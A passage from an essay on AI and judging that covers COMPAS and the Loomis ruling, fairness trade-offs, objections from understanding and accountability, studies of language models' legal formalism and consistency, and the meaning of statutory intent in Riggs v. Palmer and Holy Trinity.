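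This is a poor argument against machines in particular because, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, the theorem applies equally to human decision-makers. A judge who grants bail by intuition also has a false-alarm rate for each group, even if nobody has calculated it. The base rates may also be misleading, because they count arrests. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51 and 39 per cent reflects policing.

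The leading ruling on such scores, the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), came two months after ProPublica published its findings. Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge refused probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He was sentenced to six years in prison and five of supervision.

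Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score whose formula was a trade secret, that the score judged him by the behaviour of a group, and that it took his sex into account. He lost on all three points. The justices reasoned that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his record in the COMPAS report and argue that the resulting score was wrong. They also accepted that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both. ProPublica's figures support this. Broward County did not use the company's separate test for women, so the same rating meant different things for each sex. Of those rated high-risk, 47.5 per cent of the women reoffended, compared with 61.2 per cent of the men.

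The Wisconsin Supreme Court restricted the use of the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or as the deciding factor in whether supervision in the community would be safe. Judges must also receive written warnings, including that the formula is secret and that some studies have raised questions about racial disparities. The justices upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge later said he would have imposed it without the score. This persuaded them that he had given the score "little or no weight", although that is hard to reconcile with his remarks at sentencing.

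The justices added that sentencing has several purposes, including deterrence and retribution, and that a prediction of reoffending bears on only some of them. COMPAS estimates the risk of reoffending, and the judge still has to weigh that risk along with other considerations.

### Who chooses the weights

Someone also has to decide how much worse it is to release a person who will reoffend than to label a harmless person dangerous. Chouldechova cites estimates that the first mistake is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as the second. Suppose it is *k* times as bad, and a defendant has a probability *q* of reoffending. A high-risk label then does less expected harm than a low-risk one if *kq* is greater than 1 − *q*, or equivalently if *q* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*). The program should therefore label defendants high-risk above a probability of about 28 per cent if *k* is 2.6, and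 above about 6 per cent if *k* is 15. The predictions are the same in both cases, and the right value of *k* cannot be determined from data about defendants.

Language models make such choices too, but less visibly. The Third Amendment to the US Constitution forbids quartering a "soldier" in a house in peacetime without the owner's consent. In *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2024) asked two models whether the amendment stops a state governor from moving into someone's home. ChatGPT answered that it does not, because a governor is not a soldier, while Claude answered that it does, because the amendment protects homes from government intrusion. A judge who consulted only one model would have received a confident answer and might not have noticed that the model had chosen between the amendment's wording and its purpose.

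Coan and Surden's *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* generalises from such cases to a "law of conservation of judgment". If a court removes value judgments from one stage of a decision, they reappear at another, such as the choice of model or the wording of the question. Coan and Surden also asked models from 2024 to decide Supreme Court cases on abortion and affirmative action. The models followed existing precedents when given no instructions about method, but overruled them when told to interpret the Constitution by its original meaning. Newer models may be harder to sway, but either the user or the model would still have to choose a method of interpretation.

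This argument shows that the choice can't be eliminated, but AI doesn't have to hide it. A well-designed program can display the weights it uses, while human judges rarely state theirs. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, discusses a bail algorithm that Kleinberg built with a different group of colleagues, using data on 758,027 defendants in New York City. In simulations, the algorithm could jail as many people as the judges had and reduce missed court dates and new arrests by 14.4 to 24.7 per cent. Alternatively, it could jail 18.5 to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing missed court dates and new arrests. When the researchers required equal release rates for every race, missed court dates and new arrests still fell by 23 per cent.

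Legislators can see from these figures what they would give up under each priority, which they could not learn by reading thousands of separate bail decisions. They would still have to choose a setting. A language model is harder to examine this way because it has no single adjustable number for the value of liberty.

### Symbols without understanding

A more radical objection is that a machine does not weigh anything, because it does not understand what it is handling. This objection usually starts from the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room with an English rulebook, which lists the Chinese characters to send out in response to those that come in. The replies convince Chinese speakers outside that the person knows Chinese, but the person does not understand any of the characters. Avery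 (2026) sets out the legal version of the argument in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, in which a model that arranges words about liberty and safety cannot recognise either as a reason, or accept blame for getting the balance wrong.

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi offers a variant that holds even if the machine never makes a mistake. He imagines a monster that predicts, word for word, what a human judge would have written, using only patterns in texts. It rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the monster can only describe how often certain characters occur together in certain documents. That explains how the ruling was produced but offers no justification for it. The same monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, because a forecast only has to be accurate, while a legal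 decision also needs a rationale.

The obvious reply is that performance is what counts. The monster's printout contains the judge's whole opinion, including the reasons, so Tom can check whether they support the order. If the opinion shows that he borrowed ten shillings and never repaid them, the unpaid debt is a good reason to make him pay, however the opinion was produced. Ebrahimi Afrouzi himself mentions the finding that judges who have not had lunch seem to give harsher sentences. He would answer that a human judge at least offers reasons as a justification, but a hungry judge's justification may have little to do with the sentence.

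Lawyers can also test how a machine responds to reasons without first settling what understanding is. They can change a fact that should matter, such as whether Tom has already repaid the loan, and see whether the ruling changes. Then they can change one that should not matter, such as his name.

Tests of this kind are necessary because a machine's stated reasons may not be what produced its ruling. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, distinguish a faithful explanation, which reveals how a system reached its output, from a merely plausible one. If Tom refutes a merely plausible explanation, he does not change what actually caused the ruling, and the system may rule against him again on another ground. People rationalise too, so machines differ from them only in degree, but the problem is serious for anyone who relies only on the text of a machine's opinion.

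The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson raise a further objection, which better performance would not answer. They argue, as Avery reports, that in a democracy whoever passes judgment under the law ought to be subject to it. A judge who imposes a long sentence for drunk driving could one day face one, but a program could not. The argument appeals partly because people who could go to prison may better understand the harm prison does. A machine might learn about that harm from prisoners' accounts, though, and some judges know little about it. But the argument also rests on equality between judge and defendant, which a machine would lack even if it weighed every interest correctly.

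### A judge who has to answer

Avery's "hard problem" is whether a machine's ruling could have the authority of law even if it matched a good judge's ruling exactly. His example is a woman who contests a fine in small-claims court. A program might apply the rules perfectly, but she would lose the value of being heard, and no person would take responsibility for the result. The cost calculation for disability benefits also left out the value of being heard.

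He has tested part of this idea in an experiment about a court that interprets a statute on the use of a public park. The text of the ruling was always the same, but in one version the judges worked alone, in another they used AI for research, and in another they merely approved an opinion that AI had researched and drafted. Participants gave the ruling markedly less moral authority when AI had drafted it, and somewhat less even when AI had only done the research.

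Avery acknowledges that such studies are few and have modest samples. The studies also measure how people feel about a ruling, not whether it deserves their obedience. A survey in 1900 might well have found that people saw a woman's ruling as less authoritative, but that would not have been an argument against women judges.

The need to be able to challenge a decision is a firmer basis for the objection. Metikoš and van Domselaar give several reasons for it, including that a challenge can correct errors and that the chance to make one treats the litigant as a person whose arguments deserve a reply. European law supports this only in part. The EU's data protection regulation gives people a right to an explanation of entirely automated decisions, but courts mostly use AI to assist judges. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, extends a similar right to systems that help judges research and interpret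 the facts or the law, but it does not settle how specific or faithful the explanation must be. ADELE, a system designed for judges in Italy and Bulgaria, can predict the outcome of a case but can't explain how it reached its prediction. A litigant whose judge used it would be in much the same position as Loomis, who could see his answers and his score but not how the answers produced the score.

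Human judges can keep the final say, and at present generally do. In 2023, Lord Justice Birss of the English Court of Appeal said he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and had put the result in a judgment. He already knew the answer, so he could check the paragraph and take responsibility for it. A judge who does not know the answer is less able to do so. Avery cites experiments in which people deferred to AI on morally difficult decisions and felt less responsible for the outcome.

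Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with risk scores in about one case in ten. Courts could similarly count how often judges depart from a system's advice. If judges almost never do, either the advice is excellent or they have stopped deciding for themselves, and an outside review of a sample of cases could help show which.

### Weighing and having the last word

Only one of these arguments, the one from understanding, would show that a machine cannot weigh legal values, and it succeeds only if weighing requires a mind by definition. If weighing means reaching decisions that respond properly to the reasons on each side, then testing can show whether a machine can do it. Incommensurability rules out a single exact score, and the fairness theorems rule out satisfying everyone, but people face both limits too. Someone must choose the weights, and the calculation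 cannot justify that choice, so a court that adopts a calculation must defend its priorities separately.

The arguments from role reversal and accountability concern who should make the final decision, so they would apply even to a machine that weighed legal values better than any judge. How much they matter probably depends on the stakes. A driver contesting a parking fine may reasonably prefer a quick and accurate ruling from a machine, with a right of appeal to a person. Someone facing six years in prison has a much stronger claim to a judge who can be held accountable for the sentence.

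## What language models do when a legal rule and justice conflict

To test how a machine weighs legal values, researchers need cases in which those values conflict. A common conflict is between a general rule and justice to the person it affects. Suppose a statute gives tenants until 30 June to ask in writing for a new lease. One tenant spends the last two weeks of June unconscious in hospital, and her letter reaches the landlord on 2 July. The deadline gives landlords time to find someone else, but the two-day delay has not harmed this landlord.

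A judge who accepts the letter is practising equity, which means departing from a general rule because applying it to this case would be unjust. Aristotle's classic defence of equity, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, is that lawmakers have to write in general terms but no general rule is right for every case, so a judge should sometimes correct the law as the lawmakers would have if they had known the facts.

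A judge who refuses the letter is practising formalism, deciding by the applicable rule alone even if the result is unjust. Formalists may feel sorry for the tenant, but they would reply that people can plan around a deadline only if courts enforce it, and that the legislature can add an exception for illness. According to *The Law of Conservation of Judgment*, a 2024 blog post by Coan and Surden, formalists since Jeremy Bentham have hoped to reduce the influence of judges' personal views, and the boldest imagined laws that a machine could apply. The legal realists of the early twentieth century answered that judges have never decided by rules alone, because policy opinions and psychological quirks also influence them.

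Equity is a form of balancing, because the judge who accepts the late letter still gives the deadline some weight. She would probably refuse a letter that came six months late, or one that came two days late because the tenant was on holiday. Ignoring the rule would therefore be as inequitable as always enforcing it.

### Law or justice, but not both

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether language models can balance a legal rule against justice. They wrote short case descriptions, called vignettes, in which a decision-maker has to choose between following a rule and responding to the circumstances. They gave these to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared the results with the decisions of laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The six experiments produced about 50,000 decisions.

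Unlike the people, the models did not balance law and equity. When the researchers told them to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, both in their decisions and in the reasoning they gave. When told to decide on the basis of justice, the models disregarded the legal rules. In the tenant's case, a judge who did the same would refuse the letter if told to follow the law. If told to decide on the basis of justice, she would ignore the deadline, even if the letter came months late.

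Katz and Zamir also tried several ways to make the models less formalistic. Telling them to consider how much sympathy a litigant deserved had some effect, as did asking them to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own, but the models remained far more rigid than people. Requiring them to give reasons or showing them precedents made little difference.

Reasons and precedents affect people more than they affect models. In *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (2025), the same two scholars ran four experiments on whether having to write reasons changes people's willingness to depart from a rule in a hard case, one where the rule and justice conflict. Lawyers generally expect writing reasons to keep a judge closer to the rules, because it encourages careful thought and exposes the writer to criticism. A model that already follows the rule nearly every time has little room to move closer,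 so the weak effect of reasons on models is not very surprising. The weak effect of precedents is harder to explain, because an earlier court's decision to relax a rule for the sake of justice is part of the law, and a model told to follow the law ought to take it into account.

*AI and the Law*, Ori Katz's overview of his research, describes a related experiment on how people and GPT-4o responded when the other party to a contract fell into genuine hardship. Some people waived their rights, and some shared the other party's losses. GPT-4o almost never shared losses, and it treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally correct. Obedience to law can't fully explain this result, because a supplier who could demand full payment from a customer whose shop has burned down can also legally accept half. GPT-4o seems to have treated permission to enforce the contract as a reason to enforce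 it.

### The general who regretted the war

Eric Posner, a law professor at Chicago, and Shivam Saran repeated experiments that other researchers had run on real judges, using full sets of court papers instead of short vignettes. In the first of these experiments, *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn asked 31 US federal judges to decide a war-crimes appeal.

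The appeal closely resembled a real one by Momčilo Perišić, the highest-ranking officer in the Yugoslav army. The army supported a Serb force that attacked Muslim civilians in Bosnia, and an international tribunal convicted Perišić of aiding and abetting the crimes. The tribunal's appeals chamber overturned the conviction in 2013 because prosecutors had not proved that he "specifically directed" his support towards the crimes.

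The researchers gave half the judges a precedent holding that prosecutors need not prove specific direction, which supported upholding the conviction, and the other half a precedent holding that they must, which supported overturning it. They also replaced Perišić with an invented defendant, either a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who showed no remorse and publicly ridiculed the tribunal. Neither man's character was relevant to the legal question.

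The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rates at which they upheld the two men's convictions differed by 45 per cent. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) reports that when 91 students from elite American law schools decided the same appeal, their decisions were strongly associated with the law and not with sympathy.

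Posner and Saran (2026) found in *Judge AI* that GPT-4o, like the students, applied the precedent correctly and disregarded the defendant's character. Most of the other models they tried gave similar results. They also wrote prompts meant to make GPT-4o decide as a federal judge would, but its decisions remained formalist.

This experiment tests something narrower than the vignettes do. The tenant's illness is a good reason to relax the deadline, because it explains why she missed it. The Croat general's later regret might be a reason for a shorter sentence, but it does not change whether he aided the crimes. A model that ignores his regret when deciding his guilt therefore has not overlooked an injustice, and most people would want a judge to ignore it too.

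### A car crash in Kansas or Nebraska

Most judges rarely handle war crimes, so Posner and Saran chose a more ordinary dispute for their second study. Gary Rodgers crashes while driving his friend Beatrice Parker, who is badly hurt. A court values her pain and suffering at $750,000. Nebraska law would let her recover all of it, and Rodgers would have to pay roughly half himself. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

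Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming courts follow a rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota courts follow a standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers designed the facts so that this would be the state where both friends lived. In half the cases, the friends lived in Nebraska and crashed in Kansas, and in the other half they lived in Kansas and crashed in Nebraska. The researchers also made either Parker or Rodgers more likeable, for example by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

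For *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave this case to 61 federal judges. Each judge had 50 minutes and a realistic file, including both sides' arguments and the full text of every source cited in them. The experiment produced at best weak evidence that the law influenced the decisions, or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did. Sympathy had no visible effect. Posner and Saran (2026) report in *Silicon Formalism* that the judges reached the legally correct result 52 per cent of the time, while GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached it every time. The only models that did worse than the judges, by a slim margin, were some older ones that had not been trained to work through a problem in steps before answering.

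With two possible answers, 52 per cent is about what a judge would score by tossing a coin. But the design is symmetrical, so several quite orderly ways of deciding would produce nearly the same figure:

| How the judge decides | Correct in Wyoming | Correct in South Dakota | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies each state's doctrine as the researchers read it | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always applies the law of the state where the crash happened | 100% | 0% | 50% |
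| Always applies Nebraska law, so that the victim recovers in full | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always favours the more sympathetic party | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The results count against the fourth of these methods, but a mixture of the others would fit the overall score. Posner and Saran also acknowledge a flaw in the design. Wyoming has a rule and South Dakota has a standard, but the two also differ in content, because Wyoming's rule is based on where the accident happened and South Dakota's standard favors the parties' home. A judge who applied the law of the place of the accident out of habit would therefore seem to follow the law in Wyoming and ignore it in South Dakota.

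The word "correct" is also debatable. A standard is supposed to leave room for judgment, and a South Dakota judge who thinks the place of the crash matters most has not clearly broken the law. Posner and Saran acknowledge this and use the word "error" only for consistency with the original study. GPT-5 treated the standard as if it were a second rule, "apply the law of the shared home", which worked here because the researchers had written the facts to suit it. Legislatures and courts usually choose standards to handle unusual facts. This experiment included none, so it can't show whether GPT-5 would have noticed them.

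### Whether the models can weigh at all

The models' formalism could have two causes. The models might be unable to weigh a rule's value against the injustice it causes, or they might be able to but have been trained or instructed not to. In the second case, a different prompt or different training might remove the formalism.

Evidence that language models have a limited ability to balance legal values comes from a study of cases at the European Court of Human Rights, where judges must balance them. In cases about free expression, the court asks whether the state interfered with expression, whether the law allowed it, whether it served a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society, which includes the proportionality test. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of recent cases and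 asked it to reason through each one and predict the outcome. One version of the prompt gave only basic directions, another included a legal expert's explanation of the four steps, and a third relied on the court's official guide to the right to free expression. Three senior law students then compared the model's reasoning in 22 cases with the court's own.

GPT-5.4 followed the form of the test very well, going through nearly all the steps even with the basic prompt. On a scale from one to five, the students gave its steps an average of 3.95 with the basic prompt and 4.45 with the expert's. With every prompt, they found the most serious shortcomings in the last step. The model's predictions were hardly more accurate than always answering "violation", which would have been right in the 77 per cent of cases where the court had found one. GPT-5.4 matched that figure with two of the prompts and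 got one more case right with the third.

One of the cases, *Tergek v Türkiye*, concerned a restriction on printouts and photocopies sent to prisoners. The court accepted that these carry a risk that published books do not, because someone can hide messages in a thick stack of copies and prison staff cannot reasonably check every page. It therefore ruled the restriction proportionate. GPT-5.4's analysis missed this practical point, and its proportionality step scored two out of five.

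That mistake is almost the opposite of what Katz and Zamir observed. GPT-5.4 gave too little weight to the state's administrative problem, and across the cases it leaned towards finding a violation. It did not apply the law in a strictly formalist way either. At the second step, it wrote that the facts "strongly" supported finding the restriction unlawful, which would have settled the case in the prisoner's favour, but it continued to the later steps anyway. However, GPT-5.4 did not have the parties' arguments, from which the court knew that nobody disputed the restriction's legal basis. The study is also small and covers one model and one right.

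An older test had a similar result. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Polish model the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models did well enough on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the judgment-writing part.

Even the models' success at applying rules may partly depend on memory. American states often have different rules on the same subject, and a model's training data will contain far more about the majority rule than about the minority one. *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, a paper by Doyle and Tucker at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tests for this using the rules on damages, hearsay evidence and agreements not to compete with a former employer. For each subject, Doyle and Tucker wrote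 8 to 12 sets of facts whose outcome depends on which rule applies. They told the model to apply the majority rule, the minority rule or one they had made up. A model that reasons from the rule it is given should do equally well with all three. They conclude that tests built on common legal materials probably overstate how well models reason.

GPT-5's perfect score calls for some caution, because its training data may have included a description of the experiment, which Klerman and Spamann published in 2022. The Wyoming and South Dakota approaches are also well known in American law. Repeating the experiment with an invented rule, such as "apply the law of the state where the driver got his licence", would show how much of the score came from reasoning.

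### Instruction and the official story

There is also good evidence that lack of ability is only part of the explanation. The models in Katz and Zamir's study could reach the just result when the researchers asked for it, so they must have been able to recognise the injustice. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar ability in newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. A law professor helped define fourteen dimensions on which judges differ, such as whether law depends on morality. Three annotators trained in jurisprudence classified 220 US Supreme Court opinions on each dimension. The annotators agreed with one another about 69 per cent of the time, and the best models agreed with the annotators nearly as often.

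In a second task, the models had to predict which side a justice had taken. They received the facts, the legal question and a profile of the justice's philosophy drawn from earlier opinions, but not the justice's name. Every case had one majority opinion and one dissent, and the dissents are more informative.

| Model | Chose the dissent's side with no profile | Chose it when given the dissenter's profile |
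|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5% | 53% |
| Average of all ten models | 9% | 41% |

With no profile, the models nearly always chose the side that had won. They may have remembered some of the outcomes, because the cases are public and the latest dates from June 2025. Profiles describing another legal philosophy changed many of the answers, so the models can reason from a view of law that is not their default. But the profiles only partly overcame that default, since on average the models still sided with the majority in 59 per cent of the cases where the profile belonged to a dissenter.

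That default may come from training. In a 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that models learn law from its "official story". Judges' published opinions explain each result as the product of rules and precedents, whatever else influenced it. The war-crimes experiment supports him. Spamann and Klöhn found that the judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's character, even though it had affected the result. A model could read many such opinions without learning that sympathy matters. This would also explain why prompting GPT-4o to imitate a federal judge had so little effect, since it would imitate judges as their opinions present them.

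Posner and Saran suggest that a second source may be developers training their models to respect the rule of law. Developers could relax that safeguard if it is the cause, but a model can't easily learn equity from texts in which it is hidden.

The most likely explanation combines these causes. The models recognise both the rule and the injustice, and they follow whichever one they are told to follow, or the rule if they are told neither. When a task requires them to compare the two, as proportionality does, they do it less well than the rest of the legal analysis. More capable models may not be less formalist. Katz and Zamir tested models that are now several generations old, but in Posner and Saran's second study, the closest thing to a repeat on newer models, the newest models were the most formalist.

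### When judges depart from the rule

Whether this is a defect depends on why human judges depart from a rule. Norton, a US bankruptcy judge in Missouri, quotes Posner and Saran's argument that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can avoid results that are bad on moral, social or policy grounds. Posner and Saran add that GPT-4o decided nearly as students do, so it must be a worse judge than professionals are, unless students are better judges than professionals.

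The comparison with students is weaker than it looks because professionals are better than students at many parts of the job, such as running a trial or spotting a dishonest witness, but could still be worse at ignoring a defendant's personality. Experience can teach judges when a rule gives a bad result, but it can also make them more confident in their first impressions.

The judges' decisions in the war-crimes experiment look more like bias than wisdom. The general's regret was irrelevant to his guilt, and the judges did not defend relying on it. The two defendants also differed in nationality, which makes the result more troubling. The judges' neglect of the precedent is easier to excuse, because Spamann and Klöhn call it weak and courts are generally freer to depart from their own earlier decisions than from a higher court's. American judges are not unusual in this. *Judges in the Lab*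 (Spamann 2021) reports a version of the experiment with 299 judges from seven countries, including France, India and China, in which precedent again had no effect.

The car crash case offers little support for either view. The judges were not favouring the likeable party, so neither that kind of bias nor compassion explains their rulings. Some may have thought that an injured woman should recover her full damages whatever the conflict-of-laws doctrine required. Others may have misread an unfamiliar area of law in the time allowed. In his lecture, Posner said the judges had made some factual and legal errors.

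Katz and Zamir's vignettes are the best evidence of wisdom, because the injustice in them is real and people responded to it without abandoning the rule. A researcher would still want to know whether people apply equity evenly. Suppose two tenants, a paramedic and a drug dealer, miss the same deadline while unconscious in hospital. A judge with a sound reason to accept the paramedic's late letter has the same reason to accept the drug dealer's. If she accepts only the paramedic's, she is responding to who the tenant is rather than to the injustice.

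A judge's willingness to state the exception openly is another useful sign. The majority in *Riggs v. Palmer* refused to let a murderer inherit and stated the principle behind its decision, so other courts could examine, limit or reject it. Nobody can appeal against a reason that the judge leaves out. A language model could help by giving a formalist second opinion. If the model's answer under the rule differs from the result the judge prefers, she has to decide whether she can justify the difference in writing.

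### What consistency gains and costs

Katz and Zamir also found that models' decisions on the same case vary far less than people's. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), an article in *Justice Quarterly*, compares GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The researchers tried prompts with and without worked examples, and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. This consistency benefits defendants, because the length of a prison sentence should not depend on which judge hears the case.

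The article also reports that the models were more accurate than the judges, which is harder to accept. Since nobody knows the correct sentence, the researchers used the judges' average as a benchmark. Every model came closer to it than the judges did. The researchers infer that the models are also closer to any plausible correct sentence, but this does not follow. Suppose five judges impose 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. Their average is 8, and they differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A program that always imposes 6 years differs from it by only 2, so it counts as more accurate than the judges. But if the correct sentence is 10 years, the program is wrong by 4 years every time, while the judges are wrong by an average of 2.8.

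Agreement among models can mislead in the same way. Raina and colleagues had three other models and the law students grade GPT-5.4's legal reasoning. The models agreed with one another more closely than the students did, after allowing for chance, but their scores corresponded only weakly to the students' average. Raina and colleagues conclude that the models share a pattern of their own, which doesn't mean their scores are right.

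A consistent error does have the advantage of being easier to find. If a program gives every burglar two years too few, a review of fifty cases will reveal it, and one correction will fix all later sentences. Errors scattered among hundreds of judges are much harder to detect and correct. But until someone notices the program's error, it affects everyone. A defendant with a bad judge can hope for a better one on appeal, but a defendant sentenced by a model has much less hope if the appeal court uses the same model.

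Disagreement between judges also helps the law improve. When courts answer a new question differently, later courts can compare the results and choose between them. Posner and Saran note the realist view that decisions which look like errors may help the law to develop and the public to accept it. A single model used everywhere would settle each new question the first time it arose. Consistency also has to be weighed against sensitivity. Both are among the five measures Katz proposes for judging these systems, along with accuracy, bias and persuasiveness. A program that refuses every late letter is perfectly consistent, but it would not take into account that the tenant was in a coma.

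Models are also not always consistent. Posner and Saran's survey of earlier research describes a study in which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme repeatedly asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win a set of hypothetical disputes. Some of the models gave unstable answers to as many as half the questions, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Those models are old, but the result is compatible with the results from newer ones. A clear rule, as in the car crash case, gives a model a basis for a consistent answer, while a finely balanced dispute may not. A court could run the same case many times and send it to a human judge whenever the answers differ.

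Different models can also reach different conclusions, as ChatGPT and Claude did about the Third Amendment. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports similar differences over breach of contract. A court system that bought one model would get uniform decisions, but only because it had bought a single model, and another supplier's model might have consistently decided the other way.

Over time, people may come to want the kind of justice that machines supply most easily. Re and Solow-Niederman distinguish "equitable justice", which relies on a judge's moral discretion, from "codified justice", and predict that AI will encourage a shift towards the second by offering efficiency and at least the appearance of impartiality. The shift would do little harm in disputes like the car crash, where the parties mainly need a predictable answer. It would do more harm in criminal cases, where many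 people consider discretion essential. Posner would keep human judges for the closest cases, which could go either way. He accepts that such a decision may be little better than chance, but he wants a person to "flip the coin so we can argue about it".

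## What the intent of a statute is and whether a machine can read it

Some lawyers think a statute has no intent beyond its words, which would mean it has no separate purpose to defeat. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "intent", which can refer to four things: what the legislators had in mind, what the text would convey to a reasonable reader, the aim a reasonable legislature would have had, or the best justification of the law today. Textualists, who read a statute by the public meaning of its words, use the second sense. Purposivists, who read the words in light of what the statute is for, draw on the other three. All four usually lead to the same result, but they did not in two American cases from the late nineteenth century.

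### The heir and the clergyman

In *Riggs v. Palmer*, a murderer claimed an inheritance from his victim. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' account of *Riggs v. Palmer*, Francis Palmer's will left small gifts to his two daughters and the rest of a large estate to his grandson Elmer. In 1882 Elmer, then sixteen, poisoned his grandfather because he feared that he was about to be disinherited. The daughters sued. Judge Earl, writing for the majority, held that the lawmakers could never have intended a murderer to benefit. This is doubtful as a claim about what the lawmakers were thinking, because they had probably never thought about murderous heirs.

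Earl's method suggests that he meant something else. He quoted an old test in which the judge imagines asking the lawmaker whether he meant to cover the case, then gives the answer an "upright and reasonable man" would have given. The test therefore identifies what a reasonable legislature would have intended, whatever the real one had in mind. Earl conceded that a reasonable reader of the text would have given Elmer the property.

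Earl's principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong is an argument about what best justifies the law, and Judge Gray made a rival argument in his dissent. Gray argued that strict rules about wills stop courts from writing a new will for a dead man and giving his estate to people he might not have chosen. The criminal law had already punished Elmer, and Gray saw no authority for judges to add to the penalty. Most readers now side with Earl, but most American courts at first rejected his decision because they thought it exceeded a judge's powers.

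The other case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States* (1892), concerned an 1885 Act that made it illegal to help a foreigner enter the country under an existing contract to perform "labor or service of any kind". A New York church had hired an English clergyman, E. Walpole Warren, as its rector, and the government sued for the penalty. Justice Brewer ruled for the church, though he conceded that the contract fell within the letter of the Act. The exceptions he mentioned from the Act included actors, lecturers, singers and domestic servants, but not clergymen.

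Brewer relied partly on the Act's title, which referred only to "labor", a word he thought nobody would apply to preaching. He also considered the problem that had led to the Act, employers shipping in foreign workers under contract at low wages. His most striking evidence was a Senate committee report. The committee wrote that it would have preferred the words "manual labor" but had left the broader wording alone in the hope that the bill would pass that session. It expected courts to read the Act as covering manual work only.

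That is unusually direct evidence of what some legislators intended, though it also shows they knew the words covered more than they intended. A reasonable legislature would probably have let Warren in too, since nobody had complained that there were too many clergymen. Brewer's last argument was that Americans are a religious people, so no court should attribute a purpose hostile to religion to their laws. He supported this with documents going back to Columbus's commission. An argument from a nation's values can lead to a different result when those values change. A judge today might justify the Act as protection for wages, and then a clergyman hired at half the usual salary would be a greater concern than a well-paid bricklayer.

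| Meaning of "intent" | The murderous heir | The English clergyman |
|---|---|---|
| What legislators had in mind | Probably nothing | Some meant manual workers only |
| What the text conveys to a reasonable reader | Elmer inherits | The contract is illegal |
| The aim of a reasonable legislature | Elmer gets nothing | The contract is legal |
| The best justification today | Elmer probably gets nothing | It depends what the Act is thought to protect |

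### Why some loopholes are bargains

Sceptics about legislative intent argue that a legislature is many people, and that on most of the issues judges must decide, there is no legislative intention to find. *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) quotes Justice Scalia's view that on most of these issues the majority of legislators "was blissfully unaware of the existence of the issue".

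Even legislators who have thought about an issue may want different things. The House committee complained in its report on the 1885 Act that imported workers lowered American wages, were bound by contract for years, and rarely became citizens. Suppose each complaint moved a third of the legislators, and they had to decide about three people hired abroad.

| Aim | Well-paid mason, bound for five years | Well-paid clergyman, free to leave | Poorly paid labourer, free to leave |
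|---|---|---|---|
| Keep wages up | Admit | Admit | Exclude |
| Stop employers binding workers | Exclude | Admit | Admit |
| Reduce immigration | Exclude | Exclude | Exclude |
| Majority vote | Exclude | Admit | Exclude |

The majority's decisions match none of the three aims. A court could say they serve a single purpose, to keep out workers who are either cheap or bound, but no legislator had that purpose.

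Statutes are compromises. A bill passes because enough legislators can accept its wording, and some may accept it only because it goes no further. Brewer concluded that Congress simply wanted to stop the influx of cheap unskilled labour, but he did not explain why the Act exempted domestic servants, many of whom must have been cheap and unskilled. Perhaps members whose constituents employed servants would otherwise have voted against the bill. If so, a court that extended the Act to housemaids to serve its purpose would undo the concession that won those members' votes.

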